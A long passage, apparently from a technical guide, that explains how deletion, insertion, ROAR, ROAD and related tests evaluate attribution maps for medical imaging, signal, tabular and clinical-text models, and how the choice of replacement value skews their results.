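A constant colour takes the least computation of any replacement and gives the same result every time. The main danger is that the model may treat the colour as evidence. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain MRI on which a transformer correctly detects a tumour. When the researchers blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible, the prediction changed to "healthy". Across the dataset, black patches pushed predictions towards "healthy" even when the researchers spared the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be. In a deletion test on this model, every map would seem good on tumour scans, because the tumour probability would fall early under any ranking, and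 bad on healthy scans, because the probability of "healthy" would stay high.

Testers also need to check which colour they are using as the replacement. Many pipelines standardise a scan by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which makes zero a medium grey. Pagonis and colleagues replaced voxels with the mean of each MRI channel because they considered zero an unnatural intensity. But they had already standardised each channel, and if they did so over the whole volume, the mean was zero, so the two replacements were identical. Displaying one half-deleted scan before the test starts would show the replacement colour.

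The image's own minimum is a less extreme replacement than black because it occurs somewhere in the scan, usually in the air around the body. Using the mean preserves overall brightness, but a flat grey square in the lung can resemble fluid or a consolidation (lung filled with something other than air). Sridhar and colleagues tried mean replacement as a remedy for the bias towards one class but found its performance inconsistent.

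Preprocessing sometimes provides a natural replacement value. Schulze-Weddige, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable AI Exploration of the Machine Learning Classification*, studied a model that separates brain haemorrhages caused by tumours from other haemorrhages on CT. Before training, the developers had set everything outside the haemorrhage and the swelling around it to zero. The researchers therefore also replaced pixels with zero, in a version of the deletion correlation that changes one pixel at a time. Grad-CAM++ scored highest of seven methods, with an average correlation of 0.49.

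Replacing pixels with zero is reasonable, since the network had seen zeros in every training image, but it inflates the score. Background pixels were already zero, so replacing them changed nothing, and any map that stays near zero outside the lesion automatically gains correlation. The mean Grad-CAM++ attribution was 0.014 in the background and 0.639 in the haemorrhage. Inside the lesion, zero isn't a neutral value. On the usual CT scale it is the density of water, which is lower than that of blood, and Schulze-Weddige and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise tumour haemorrhages by their lower density.

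Blurring removes fine detail and keeps the broad pattern of light and dark, so it suits small, sharp findings such as a fracture line. A large pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) remains visible after most blurring, so a deletion test would show little change. In an insertion test that starts from a blurred image, much of the evidence would already be there.

Another option is to fill the gap with real tissue. Han and Kim filled the ventricle with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the ultrasound image, because zeros would have produced a black area, which the model could respond to. Random pixels keep the brightness values realistic but destroy the structure. The filling was probably brighter than the blood it replaced, since blood looks darker on ultrasound than the heart muscle around it, so this method isn't perfectly neutral. Random filling also needs to be repeated. Han and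 Kim used two independent batches of three draws per case and estimated the reliability of the combined result at 0.90 to 0.98.

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the removed region with healthy tissue. Geiger and colleagues built two such models. The first compresses the image into a short code, adjusts the code until the classifier's output moves towards "healthy", and turns it back into an image. This is circular, because the classifier under test affects what replaces its own evidence. The second, a diffusion model, avoids this problem because it doesn't use the classifier. It adds noise to the image and then removes it while steering towards the healthy class.

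Generated images also tend to differ from the originals in more than the disease. When Geiger and colleagues subtracted them from the originals, between 87% and 97% of the total difference lay outside the area the experts had marked. A tester can limit these extra changes by copying only the patch being replaced from the generated image into the original, but the patch may not match its surroundings.

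Attention masking avoids the choice of a colour, but works only for transformers. The attention weight that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is a score that the network computes for the pair. To remove patch $j$, the tester sets $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity for every $i$. The weight becomes zero, and the weights of the other patches grow so that they still add up to 1. Nothing has to fill the hole. The smallest possible unit is one patch, and a model that always had every patch during training may still behave oddly when half of them are gone.

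### Four replacements on breast MRI

Poolpol and colleagues compared four of these replacements on the breast MRI classifier introduced earlier. They used 1,022 scans of single breasts from the public part of ODELIA, a 2025 challenge dataset. Each scan is labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They split the scans by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and the rest for testing. The model processes a scan slice by slice with a pretrained vision transformer, then combines the slices with a second transformer.

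Its performance was moderate, with an average AUC of 0.73. It did best on malignant cases, with an AUC of 0.81, but found only 53% of them.

They tested seven attribution methods. Two, last-layer attention and attention rollout, use only attention weights. The other five (Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR) also use gradients for a chosen class, and GMAR came in two versions. The scans were standardised, so "black" meant −10 and "white" meant +10, both outside the test set's intensity range. The third replacement was each image's own minimum and the fourth was attention masking. They removed 5% of the patches at each step. The deletion scores below are again averaged over the three classes.

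| Ranking | Black | White | Image minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR (both versions) | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black replacement, the best method beat the random ranking by 0.009, and their confidence intervals overlapped. With attention masking, the gap was 0.176. A hospital that ran only the test with black replacement would have concluded that none of the maps was much better than chance.

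The black scores are all close to one third, which suggests that a few black patches are enough to push the model to the same output for every scan. The three class probabilities add up to 1, so their average would then be about one third under any ranking, provided that each group of cases is scored on the probability of its own class. Poolpol and colleagues also suspect that the unnatural intensities caused the problem. A less extreme black might have done better, as the image minimum did.

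They conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement, but the table supports a weaker version of this. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM took the top two places with every replacement, and their scores never differed by more than 0.010. Gradient Attention Rollout came first with black, Grad-CAM came first with white and with the image minimum, and they tied under attention masking. The replacement had its largest effect on how far the test could separate good maps from random ones. The lower places are hard to judge, partly because the paper gives GMAR a score of 0.412 under attention masking in one table and about 0.445 in another.

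The best-scoring method also depended on how the curve was summarized. With attention masking, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score (0.637, compared with 0.505 for the random ranking). Over the first 30% of removals, Gradient Attention Rollout did slightly better, with an average model confidence of about 0.37, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.58 for random removal.

Poolpol and colleagues raise another problem, fairness between methods. The target score belongs to one class, and a gradient method can produce a map for that class, whereas a pure attention map is the same for every class. To make the comparison fairer, they also made class-agnostic versions of the gradient methods by averaging each method's maps over the three classes. They used absolute gradients so that evidence for and against a class wouldn't cancel out.

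Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random, and Gradient Attention Rollout's worsened from 0.336 to 0.409. Last-layer attention scored 0.407 and attention rollout 0.413, so the two leading methods no longer had an advantage. Much of that advantage had probably come from targeting a specific class, although the switch to absolute gradients may also have worsened their scores. GMAR scored almost the same in both versions, which suggests that its maps barely depend on the class. A results table that mixes class-specific maps with maps that ignore the class will tend to favour the class-specific ones.

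The study uses only one, fairly weak model, compares replacements for deletion only, and leaves out blurring and inpainting. Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because it removes a patch from the computation entirely and separates the methods more clearly. Clear separation is desirable, but the resulting ranking could still be wrong.

### Patient records

The replacement matters just as much for a model simple enough to check by hand. Suppose a risk score adds 0.02 for each year of age and 0.5 for each mmol/L of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. A patient aged 80 with a lactate of 3.0 scores 1.6 + 1.5 = 3.1. In a model like this, removing a feature lowers the score by its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the replacement.

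| Replacement | Drop from removing age | Drop from removing lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for both | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Reference values: 65 years, 1.5 mmol/L | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Intensive-care averages: 65 years, 2.5 mmol/L | 0.3 | 0.25 |

When zeros replace the features, age seems slightly more important than lactate. With the reference values, lactate matters more than twice as much as age. With the averages of an imaginary intensive-care unit, where most patients have raised lactate, age is again more important. The replacement values also change which map gets the better (lower) deletion score. With zeros, a map that ranks age first does better, scoring 1.525 against 1.575 for one that ranks lactate first. With the reference values, the lactate map does better, scoring 2.46 against 2.69.

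Both maps describe the model correctly, but for different comparisons, so the tester has to choose the comparison that suits the clinical question. Replacing lactate with zero compares the patient with a newborn who has no lactate at all, which isn't a useful comparison. For an emergency department, typical values from its own patients are a better choice. Some features, such as sex, have no neutral value, and for these the tester can average the model's output over the values that occur.

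Laboratory values rarely change alone. For example, creatinine and urea both rise when the kidneys fail. If the tester sets creatinine to normal and leaves urea very high, the record has a combination of values that few patients have, and the remaining urea value may keep the prediction from changing. Drawing the new creatinine value from patients with similar urea makes the record realistic, but the new value will be nearly as high as the original, so the removal will seem to have little effect even if the model uses only creatinine. Treating the kidney tests as one feature and replacing them together often gives a clearer result, but it doesn't show which of them the model used.

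Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, note that correlation between features may distort SHAP values. They instead generate many altered versions of a patient's record, separate those that flip the prediction from those that don't, and rank highest the features whose values differ most between the two groups. On public diabetes and heart disease datasets, this ranking did better than SHAP and LIME on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It doesn't fully solve the correlation problem, because it compares the two groups one feature at a time.

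Marking a feature as missing can also give the model information. Doctors usually order a lactate test because they are worried about a patient, so the absence of a result is mildly reassuring, and a model trained on hospital records can learn this. If the tester "removes" lactate by marking it as missing, the model's risk estimate may fall because a missing result is associated with patients whose doctors saw no need for the test. Filling the gap with a typical value has the opposite fault, since it hides any information that the gap carried.

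*ITU-DESC* (2026), a dementia risk score built on the UK Biobank cohort, shows how the handling of missing values can change feature rankings. Its developers filled each gap with a random draw that didn't depend on the participant, to remove any information in the pattern of missing entries. They then refitted the model on the same 38 features and let the algorithm handle missing values itself. The six most important features stayed the same, but length of mobile phone use fell from 25th to 34th place. The developers relied on features that ranked highly in both versions, which is a sensible precaution for deletion tests too.

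Other work finds larger effects. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) cites several studies in which the method of filling in missing data changed the explanations, including Shapley values (which SHAP estimates). *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) examines hospitals that each lack whole groups of measurements. Filling in those measurements before computing Shapley values systematically biased the results, with a mean squared error up to 3.1 times that of methods that don't fill them in.

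Removing features can skew a model's predictions even when the model has built-in support for missing values. Sridhar and colleagues tested XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method that accepts missing entries directly. On a breast cancer dataset and a dataset of fetal heart recordings, marking features as missing skewed the predictions more than replacing them with their means did.

Sometimes it makes sense to treat a whole source of data as one feature. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) does this with each modality, or kind of patient data, when explaining a predicted conversion within 36 months. The chosen strategy for missing data determines what replaces an absent modality, and the Shapley calculation uses the same replacement when it removes one. This keeps the explanation consistent with how the system treats patients who really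 lack that modality.

Some newer systems turn the record into text for a language model, so a feature can be removed without putting anything in its place. *TabSHAP* (2026) describes a test on heart disease data that deletes one name-value pair at a time, such as the entry for cholesterol, and tracks the probability of the original prediction. The shortened record is still readable, but it doesn't show whether a missing value is unknown or was never measured, so the concern about informative gaps remains.

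### ECGs, speech and other signals

Setting part of an electrocardiogram (ECG) to zero has very different effects depending on the part, even though zero seems a natural replacement because it is the flat line between heartbeats. In ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart muscle), the ST segment after the main spike moves away from the flat line, so setting it to zero makes it look normal. Setting the main spike to zero removes the heartbeat from the trace. Any model would probably react to that, so a zero-replacement test favours maps that highlight tall spikes.

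Many attribution maps tend to follow the height of the signal. In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) applied 13 gradient-based methods to networks for four heart conditions. For Integrated Gradients, the average rank correlation between attribution and signal height was 0.69. For ischaemia, one method put 4.6% of its attribution on the ST segment, while a modified version that ignores the size of the signal put 63.8% there. A random map would have put 38.1% there. The study compared the maps with clinical guidelines, so it assessed plausibility rather than faithfulness. But the two maps describe the same network and can hardly both be faithful. A deletion test could help decide between them only if its replacement didn't also depend on height.

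Some evidence in an ECG is a duration. In atrioventricular block, the interval from the start of the small P wave to the main spike is too long. Flattening the trace between them doesn't shorten the interval, so the tester has to change the timing itself. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) takes this approach with a system that names the cue behind its classification, which can be the width of the main spike, the P wave or the regularity of the rhythm. The researchers disrupted the named cue in 160 heartbeats and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from matched disturbances of unrelated parts. They judged the explanations at least partially faithful.

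The model's internal representation can also rule out a replacement. The classifier in *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) represents each stretch of a signal as a mixture of learned patterns, with shares that add up to 1. Replacing a stretch with zeros makes the shares add up to 0, which no real signal can produce. The researchers therefore also tried two valid mixtures, one with equal shares for all patterns and one with the average shares at that position in the training data. The second is probably closer to what the classifier normally receives.

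Silence is a risky replacement in speech recordings for the same reason that black is on a chest X-ray. *AQFormer* (Usha and Alex, 2026) classifies words spoken by people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and reports deletion and insertion scores for maps over time and frequency. Its own explanation method detects unusual pauses, a sign of the disorder, so silencing part of such a recording may add a symptom. Background noise from the same recording would be safer.

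### Words in clinical text

With text, the tester can delete a word or replace it with a placeholder (masking). Deletion closes the gap and can produce fluent text with a different meaning. For example, deleting the first word of "no sign of pneumonia" leaves "sign of pneumonia". Masking keeps the other words in their positions, but the placeholder itself may change the output of a model that has never had one in its input. Islam, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble transformer with post-hoc explanations for depression emotion and severity detection*, compare masking with deletion as part of their evaluation.

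Language models split rare words, including many medical terms, into pieces. Removing one piece of "pneumothorax" leaves enough for the model to reconstruct the word, so whole words are usually a better unit to remove. Whole phrases are better still where negation matters.

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, tested a model that detects dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. The model receives each transcript in a template that ends with a blank for the diagnosis, and predicts the missing word. It was right for 83% of the test transcripts. But masking the words that Integrated Gradients had ranked highest, or masking and then restoring them, changed the dementia probability only weakly or in the wrong direction. Many of those words came from the picture task or from transcription conventions.

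They ranked the words in two ways, by how strongly each one supported a diagnosis of dementia and by the absolute size of its attribution. In a ranking by absolute size, words that count against dementia are removed along with those that count for it, and their effects on the predicted probability partly cancel. Ranking by signed value therefore suits a test that follows the probability of one class.

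Masking may also suit this model poorly, because the model's only task is to fill in a blank reserved for the diagnosis. If the tester uses the same blank symbol for removed words, the transcript gains many blanks that look like the one for the diagnosis. This could explain part of the weak result. Running the test again with the words deleted instead of masked would help to find out.

### Replacements by type of data

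The table lists reasonable starting points. Important tests benefit from using at least two replacements that would fail in different ways.

| Data | Sensible replacements | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | Inpainted healthy tissue; blur for small findings | Black can imitate a pneumothorax, and grey can imitate fluid |
| CT | Typical value of the surrounding tissue; zero if preprocessing already uses it as background | Black is air; white can be bone or fresh blood |
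| MRI | Image minimum or channel mean; attention masking for transformers | Zero means grey after standardisation; extreme values can swamp the test |
| Ultrasound video | Pixels sampled from the same picture, in every frame | Neighbouring frames keep the evidence; random filling needs repetition |
| Laboratory values | Typical values for the relevant patients; related tests replaced together | Zero is often impossible; the choice of reference group can reverse the order |
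| Entries that are often missing | Both a typical value and "missing", reported separately | "Missing" may tell the model that nobody ordered the test |
| ECG | A normal segment of the same length; altered timing for intervals | Zero can repair one segment and destroy another |
| Speech | Background noise from the same recording | Silence can imitate a symptom |
| Clinical notes | Both masking and deletion, on whole words or phrases | Deletion can reverse a negation; placeholders may be unfamiliar to the model |

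## Telling lost evidence from an unfamiliar input

Most half-deleted scans look unlike anything in the training data, however carefully the tester chooses the replacement pixels. A fall in the target score may therefore reflect lost evidence or an arbitrary response to an unfamiliar image, and the deletion curve looks the same either way.

Suppose a model gives a pneumonia probability of 0.90 for a chest X-ray, and an explanation map marks the opacity as important. Covering the opacity with a grey square lowers the probability to 0.40, but covering the shoulder with a square of the same size lowers it to 0.45. Most of the first drop therefore probably came from the unfamiliar square rather than the loss of the opacity, so the drop is weak evidence for the map.

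Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was therefore still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

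The disturbance depends on the arrangement of the replaced pixels as well as their number, because scattered specks and a solid hole affect a network differently. Different attribution methods produce different arrangements, so the plain test can rank maps wrongly as well as score them all too low, even though every map in a comparison is subject to the same difficulty.

### How much of each score comes from unfamiliar images

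In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard and colleagues ran both tests on a standard ImageNet network, ResNet50, with more than 15 attribution methods and 11 replacements. Five of the replacements were flat colours, two were random noise, two shuffled the image's own pixels and two scrambled its frequency content. The methods' ranking on the deletion test depended so much on the replacement that a tester could choose a replacement to favour a particular method.

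The ranking on the insertion test hardly changed, but about 80% of the insertion score accumulated on strongly out-of-distribution images, so the stable ranking is a weaker reason to prefer insertion than it seems. For deletion, 80% of the score came from steps at which the images were still fairly close to the training data. Unfamiliarity was measured as the distance between the network's internal representation of each partly restored image and that of the nearest training image.

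They attribute insertion's stable ranking to its starting point, an entirely unfamiliar image, which gives the best scores to maps that bring the network back to familiar images in the fewest steps. This would happen with almost any replacement, so the stable ranking would show a shared bias rather than reliability. On a vision transformer, insertion was less stable and deletion was as unstable as before. Subtracting one score from the other didn't remove the dependence on the replacement.

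These results come from photographs, and the breast MRI study found more stability, at least for the two leading methods. Still, agreement across replacements doesn't prove that an insertion score is sound.

The lactate example showed that the replacement can change the best ranking even for a linear model. Picard and colleagues worked out which attribution methods benefit from each choice, using the general form

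$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

In a linear model, replacing feature $i$ with zero lowers the output by $w_ix_i$, so removing the features with the largest products first gives the lowest deletion score. Integrated Gradients with a zero reference, occlusion, RISE and Gradient × Input (each gradient multiplied by the feature's value) all rank features by this product, so all four achieve that lowest score.

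The second replacement adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the feature. On average this changes the output by $w_i/2$, whatever the value of $x_i$, so the best order depends on the weights alone. Picard and colleagues conclude that plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, are optimal under this replacement.

Their proof is missing a minus sign here. Noise with a positive average raises the output when the weight is positive, so removing the largest weights first gives the worst deletion score. The result is correct if the noise lowers the values on average, and the main point still holds. Suppose feature A has weight 3 and value 0.2, and feature B has weight 1 and value 0.9. If removing a feature sets it to zero, removing B lowers the output by 0.9 and removing A lowers it by 0.6, so B should go first. If removing a feature adds noise that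 subtracts 0.5 on average, the drops are 0.5 for B and 1.5 for A, so A should go first.

A ranking can change with the replacement even for a linear model, which doesn't behave erratically on unusual inputs. Such a change is therefore not enough to show that unfamiliar images caused it, because the two replacements may define different comparisons.

### A replacement computed from the model

A good replacement should remove information and keep the image familiar to the network. Picard and colleagues measured information removal by how far the network's raw outputs fell, and familiarity by the image's distance to the nearest training image. The existing replacements that removed more information also produced less familiar images.

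Their remedy is to compute a replacement image for each network. An optimiser adjusts an image until the activations entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \lVert h(x) \rVert^2$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of those activations. To keep the image statistically similar to a photograph, the optimiser holds the strength of each spatial frequency at the average for the dataset and changes only how the frequencies line up. The result differs between networks but is the same for every image under test. It gave a better compromise between the two properties than the existing replacements.

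This requires one optimisation per model and access to the model's internals. They acknowledge that the optimiser may not find the best solution. They showed that the new replacement does well on the two properties, but not that it ranks maps correctly. The whole replacement image is neutral for the network, but a piece of it pasted into the middle of a lung may not be.

### Retraining after removal

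Hooker and colleagues proposed a different remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester computes a map for every training and test image with the original model, then replaces the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. The tester then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means a better map. The replaced pixels are no longer unfamiliar to the network, because it was trained on images that contain them.

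Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient method) are popular, but all three did worse than a random ranking on three collections of photographs. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared gradients, while VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

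The experiment needed 540 altered datasets and five training runs on each, for a total of 2,700 runs. A hospital comparing four maps and a random ranking at five removal levels, with five repeats, would need 125 runs. It would also need the training data, which the buyer of a commercial model usually doesn't have.

A more basic problem is that the retrained network is not the one that produced the maps. Hooker and colleagues accept this but argue the test is still meaningful. If accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. If it doesn't drop, the pixels were either useless or redundant. For a clinical model with a shortcut, the tester often needs to know which.

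Suppose half the patients in a dataset have a pneumothorax, and the deployed model relies only on chest drains to detect it, with an accuracy of 0.90. An imaginary editing tool removes every drain without leaving a trace. The deployed model now gives the same output for every X-ray, so its accuracy falls to 0.50. A model retrained on the edited X-rays learns to use the lung edge, which the deployed model ignored, and reaches 0.88.

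| Removed from all images | Accuracy of the deployed model | Accuracy of a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Drains | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Lung edges | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The drain looks unimportant in the last column, barely different from the lung edge, although the deployed model depended on it completely. The 0.88 is useful to a developer because it shows that a model without the shortcut would be only slightly less accurate. But it doesn't show whether the heatmap is faithful to the model a hospital already runs. *GANMEX* (2020), which used both kinds of test, likewise says that plain removal measures a particular model, while ROAR is more an indicator of the key features in the dataset.

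The artificial example that Hooker and colleagues used to support retraining has the same ambiguity. They generated 16 features, four of which carried the signal, and fitted a linear model. When they removed the other 12 first, the original model's accuracy dropped quickly, while retrained models kept their accuracy until the signal features began to be removed. They concluded that the test without retraining had wrongly rewarded a terrible ranking. However, all 16 features shared a large noise term, and a least-squares model generally gives weight to the 12 features without signal because they let it subtract that noise. Removing them therefore takes away information the original model used.

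### When the shape of the hole reveals the class

Retraining can also teach the model to use the positions of the missing pixels as cues, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted. In the drain example, a cruder editing tool might leave a grey, tube-shaped gap in every X-ray that had contained a drain. The retrained model could then learn to detect the gap, and its accuracy would return to 0.90.

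Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give an even simpler case in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. A classifier has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A faithful map marks the object, so deleting the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network can classify the image from the hole's position alone, so the faithful map gets a terrible score.

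They describe the leak with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask (the set of removed positions) and $x'$ the altered image, then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C\mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C\mid x')$$

The left side determines the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third cancels the second if the altered image hides where the holes are. With a flat grey replacement, the holes are visible, so the third term is zero and the result includes all the information from the mask's shape.

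To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network using only the masks of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from one attribution method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Clinical studies can have the same problem. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) applied ROAR to brain recordings from people with and without autism. It used an average map for each group and each facial emotion to choose which values to suppress. If each emotion had its own mask, the positions of the missing values would identify the emotion.

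### Hiding the hole by interpolation

Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving the four direct neighbours a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 100 and the diagonal ones 40, the new pixel gets 400/6 + 160/12 = 80. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise to prevent a network from recognising the exact averages.

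Filling in removed pixels by interpolation, rather than with a fixed colour, made the tests much more consistent. With a fixed colour, the rankings of explanation methods from removing the most important pixels first had a correlation of about zero with those from removing the least important first. With interpolation, the correlation was 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed well, with a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. Rong and colleagues therefore drop the retraining, which cuts the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

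ROAD skips retraining, so it tests the deployed model, which is a big advantage for a hospital. But the evidence for ROAD is agreement between tests, and two tests can agree and both be wrong. Interpolation also fills the removed area with whatever surrounds it. This should work well for a thin drain crossing the lung, because the neighbouring pixels are lung. If a map marks the middle of a large pleural effusion, interpolation will rebuild the effusion from its rim, and the target score will barely change.

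Neither ROAR nor ROAD corrects for the shape of the marked regions. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before running the tests. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

Blurring might sometimes improve a map by removing noise that hid a good ranking, so these counts alone don't prove that the tests are biased. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph without using any map. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the missing half consisted of random pixels, but only 28% when it was one random rectangle. Neither removal depended on a model, so the difference comes entirely from the shape of the missing area. A coarse Grad-CAM map, which removes solid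 regions, may therefore have an advantage over a fine-grained gradient map even if it identifies important pixels no better. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry each map is alongside its score.

### The 2025 critique of retraining tests

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, start from the suspicious result that well-founded methods did worse than random under ROAR. They argue that the test requires a map to mark every feature informative about the class, while an attribution map can only show what the model learned. Information the model never used stays in the images, and the retrained network uses it.

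They also identify a problem with negative attributions. Suppose a classifier separates benign from malignant breast lesions, and a pattern of calcium deposits is common in malignant lesions but also occurs in some benign ones. In a benign scan, the pattern counts against the prediction, so it gets a negative attribution and ranks at the bottom. ROAR removes the pattern from the malignant scans, where it ranks high, and leaves it in the benign ones. The pattern then occurs only in benign scans, so the retrained network can treat it as a certain sign of a benign lesion.

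Ranking features by the absolute size of their attributions fixes this problem but not the redundancy. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked features, remove the rest and retrain the network, so that higher accuracy means a better map. On three small image collections, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random under ROAR, as in the original study. Under the keep-the-top test, Integrated Gradients came first on all three collections.

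They expected Integrated Gradients to score best on theoretical grounds and counted that result as evidence for the new test, which is somewhat circular. They also replaced the removed pixels with those of the reference image that Integrated Gradients uses, so the test may favour that method. The shape of the mask can still reveal the class, but this now raises a map's score instead of lowering it. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping features and found that it barely separated the methods.

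Keeping features wouldn't solve the problem in the drain example either. A network retrained on images with only the drain would reach about 0.90, and one retrained on images with only the lung edge would reach 0.88, so the test still wouldn't show which of the two the deployed model used.

A variant from Cai and colleagues does better on this point by freezing all the layers of the original model except the last and retraining only that one. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the usual training passes, it is about 100 times faster than full retraining. If the frozen layers of the drain detector never learned to represent the lung edge, the new last layer can't use it, and accuracy stays near 0.50 when only the edge remains. This safeguard is incomplete because layers pretrained on other images may represent edges that the original last layer ignored.

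On ImageNet, this variant's results differed between networks. On one transformer, Integrated Gradients was indistinguishable from random removal, so the new tests don't consistently support the method. Still, the critique makes a poor ROAR score weak evidence against a map. Before rejecting a method because it "failed ROAR", a tester should check how the study handled negative attributions.

### Generating what might have been there

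Generative infilling keeps the image realistic without retraining the classifier, but it also changes what it means for a feature to be missing. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between replacing a feature with a reference value regardless of the other features and averaging over the values that are likely given those features. A grey square takes the first approach and infilling the second. The two are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent, and the pixels in an image are not.

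But, as with creatinine and urea, the generator may restore the removed evidence from its surroundings. Picard and colleagues give the well-known example of a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A faithful map marks the snow, the tester removes it, and the generator fills the gap with more snow. When the tester removes the dog as well, the generator adds still more snow. The target score never falls, so the faithful map fails the test. In another example, a random mask and a structured one led to almost the same reconstruction, so their deletion scores would have been similar.

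The medical equivalent would be a classifier that recognises the general look of X-rays taken with a portable machine at the bedside of very sick patients. Steering the generator towards healthy tissue, as Geiger and colleagues did, can stop it from rebuilding a lesion, but it might well restore the look of a bedside X-ray. Infilling is therefore safer for testing whether a model uses a lesion than for finding shortcuts spread across the image. It also needs a generator trained on suitable scans, and several fills per gap, because each fill is only one of many possibilities.

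### Preparing the model for missing pieces

Fine-tuning can also make images with missing pieces less unfamiliar to the model. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the model on images with randomly chosen pieces removed. The masks don't come from any explanation map, so they can't reveal the class, and the same copy can be used to test every method in the comparison.

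The test then never removes more of an image than was removed during the copy's training. Suppose a radiograph has 100 patches, the limit is 10 and a map marks 40 patches as important. The tester removes a random 10 of the 40, records whether the prediction is still correct, and averages over many draws. Removing 10 of the 60 unmarked patches in the same way should reduce accuracy much less.

Zheng and colleagues checked the test by adding increasing amounts of random noise to good maps, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. For Grad-CAM maps on small photographs, F-Fidelity's ranking had a correlation of 0.60 with the correct one when they removed important features, where 1 is perfect and −1 is exactly reversed. Plain removal scored −0.81 and ROAR −0.99, so both tended to rank the noisier maps higher. One likely reason is that noise breaks up Grad-CAM's solid regions into specks,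 which disturb an unprepared network more when removed.

In several other experiments, removing a random part of the marked features worked perfectly without any fine-tuning, so some of the benefit comes from removing fewer features at a time. The experiments covered photographs, text and sensor recordings, but no medical images.

F-Fidelity still tests a modified copy rather than the deployed model. A developer can avoid this by training the clinical model itself on randomly masked scans before release, if this doesn't reduce its accuracy on intact scans. The deletion test would then apply to the model that clinicians use. A hospital that buys a finished model doesn't have this option.

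Another approach is to change the image slightly instead of removing parts of it. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) adds a faint copy of the attribution map to the image in small steps and records how fast accuracy falls. In tests on photographs and on small images of tissue, skin and blood cells, plain gradients did best. This result is close to guaranteed, since the gradient is by definition the direction in which a small change has the greatest effect. The test measures sensitivity to tiny changes, but a model may be insensitive to those and still depend on a whole lesion.

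### Signs of trouble in a deletion or insertion test

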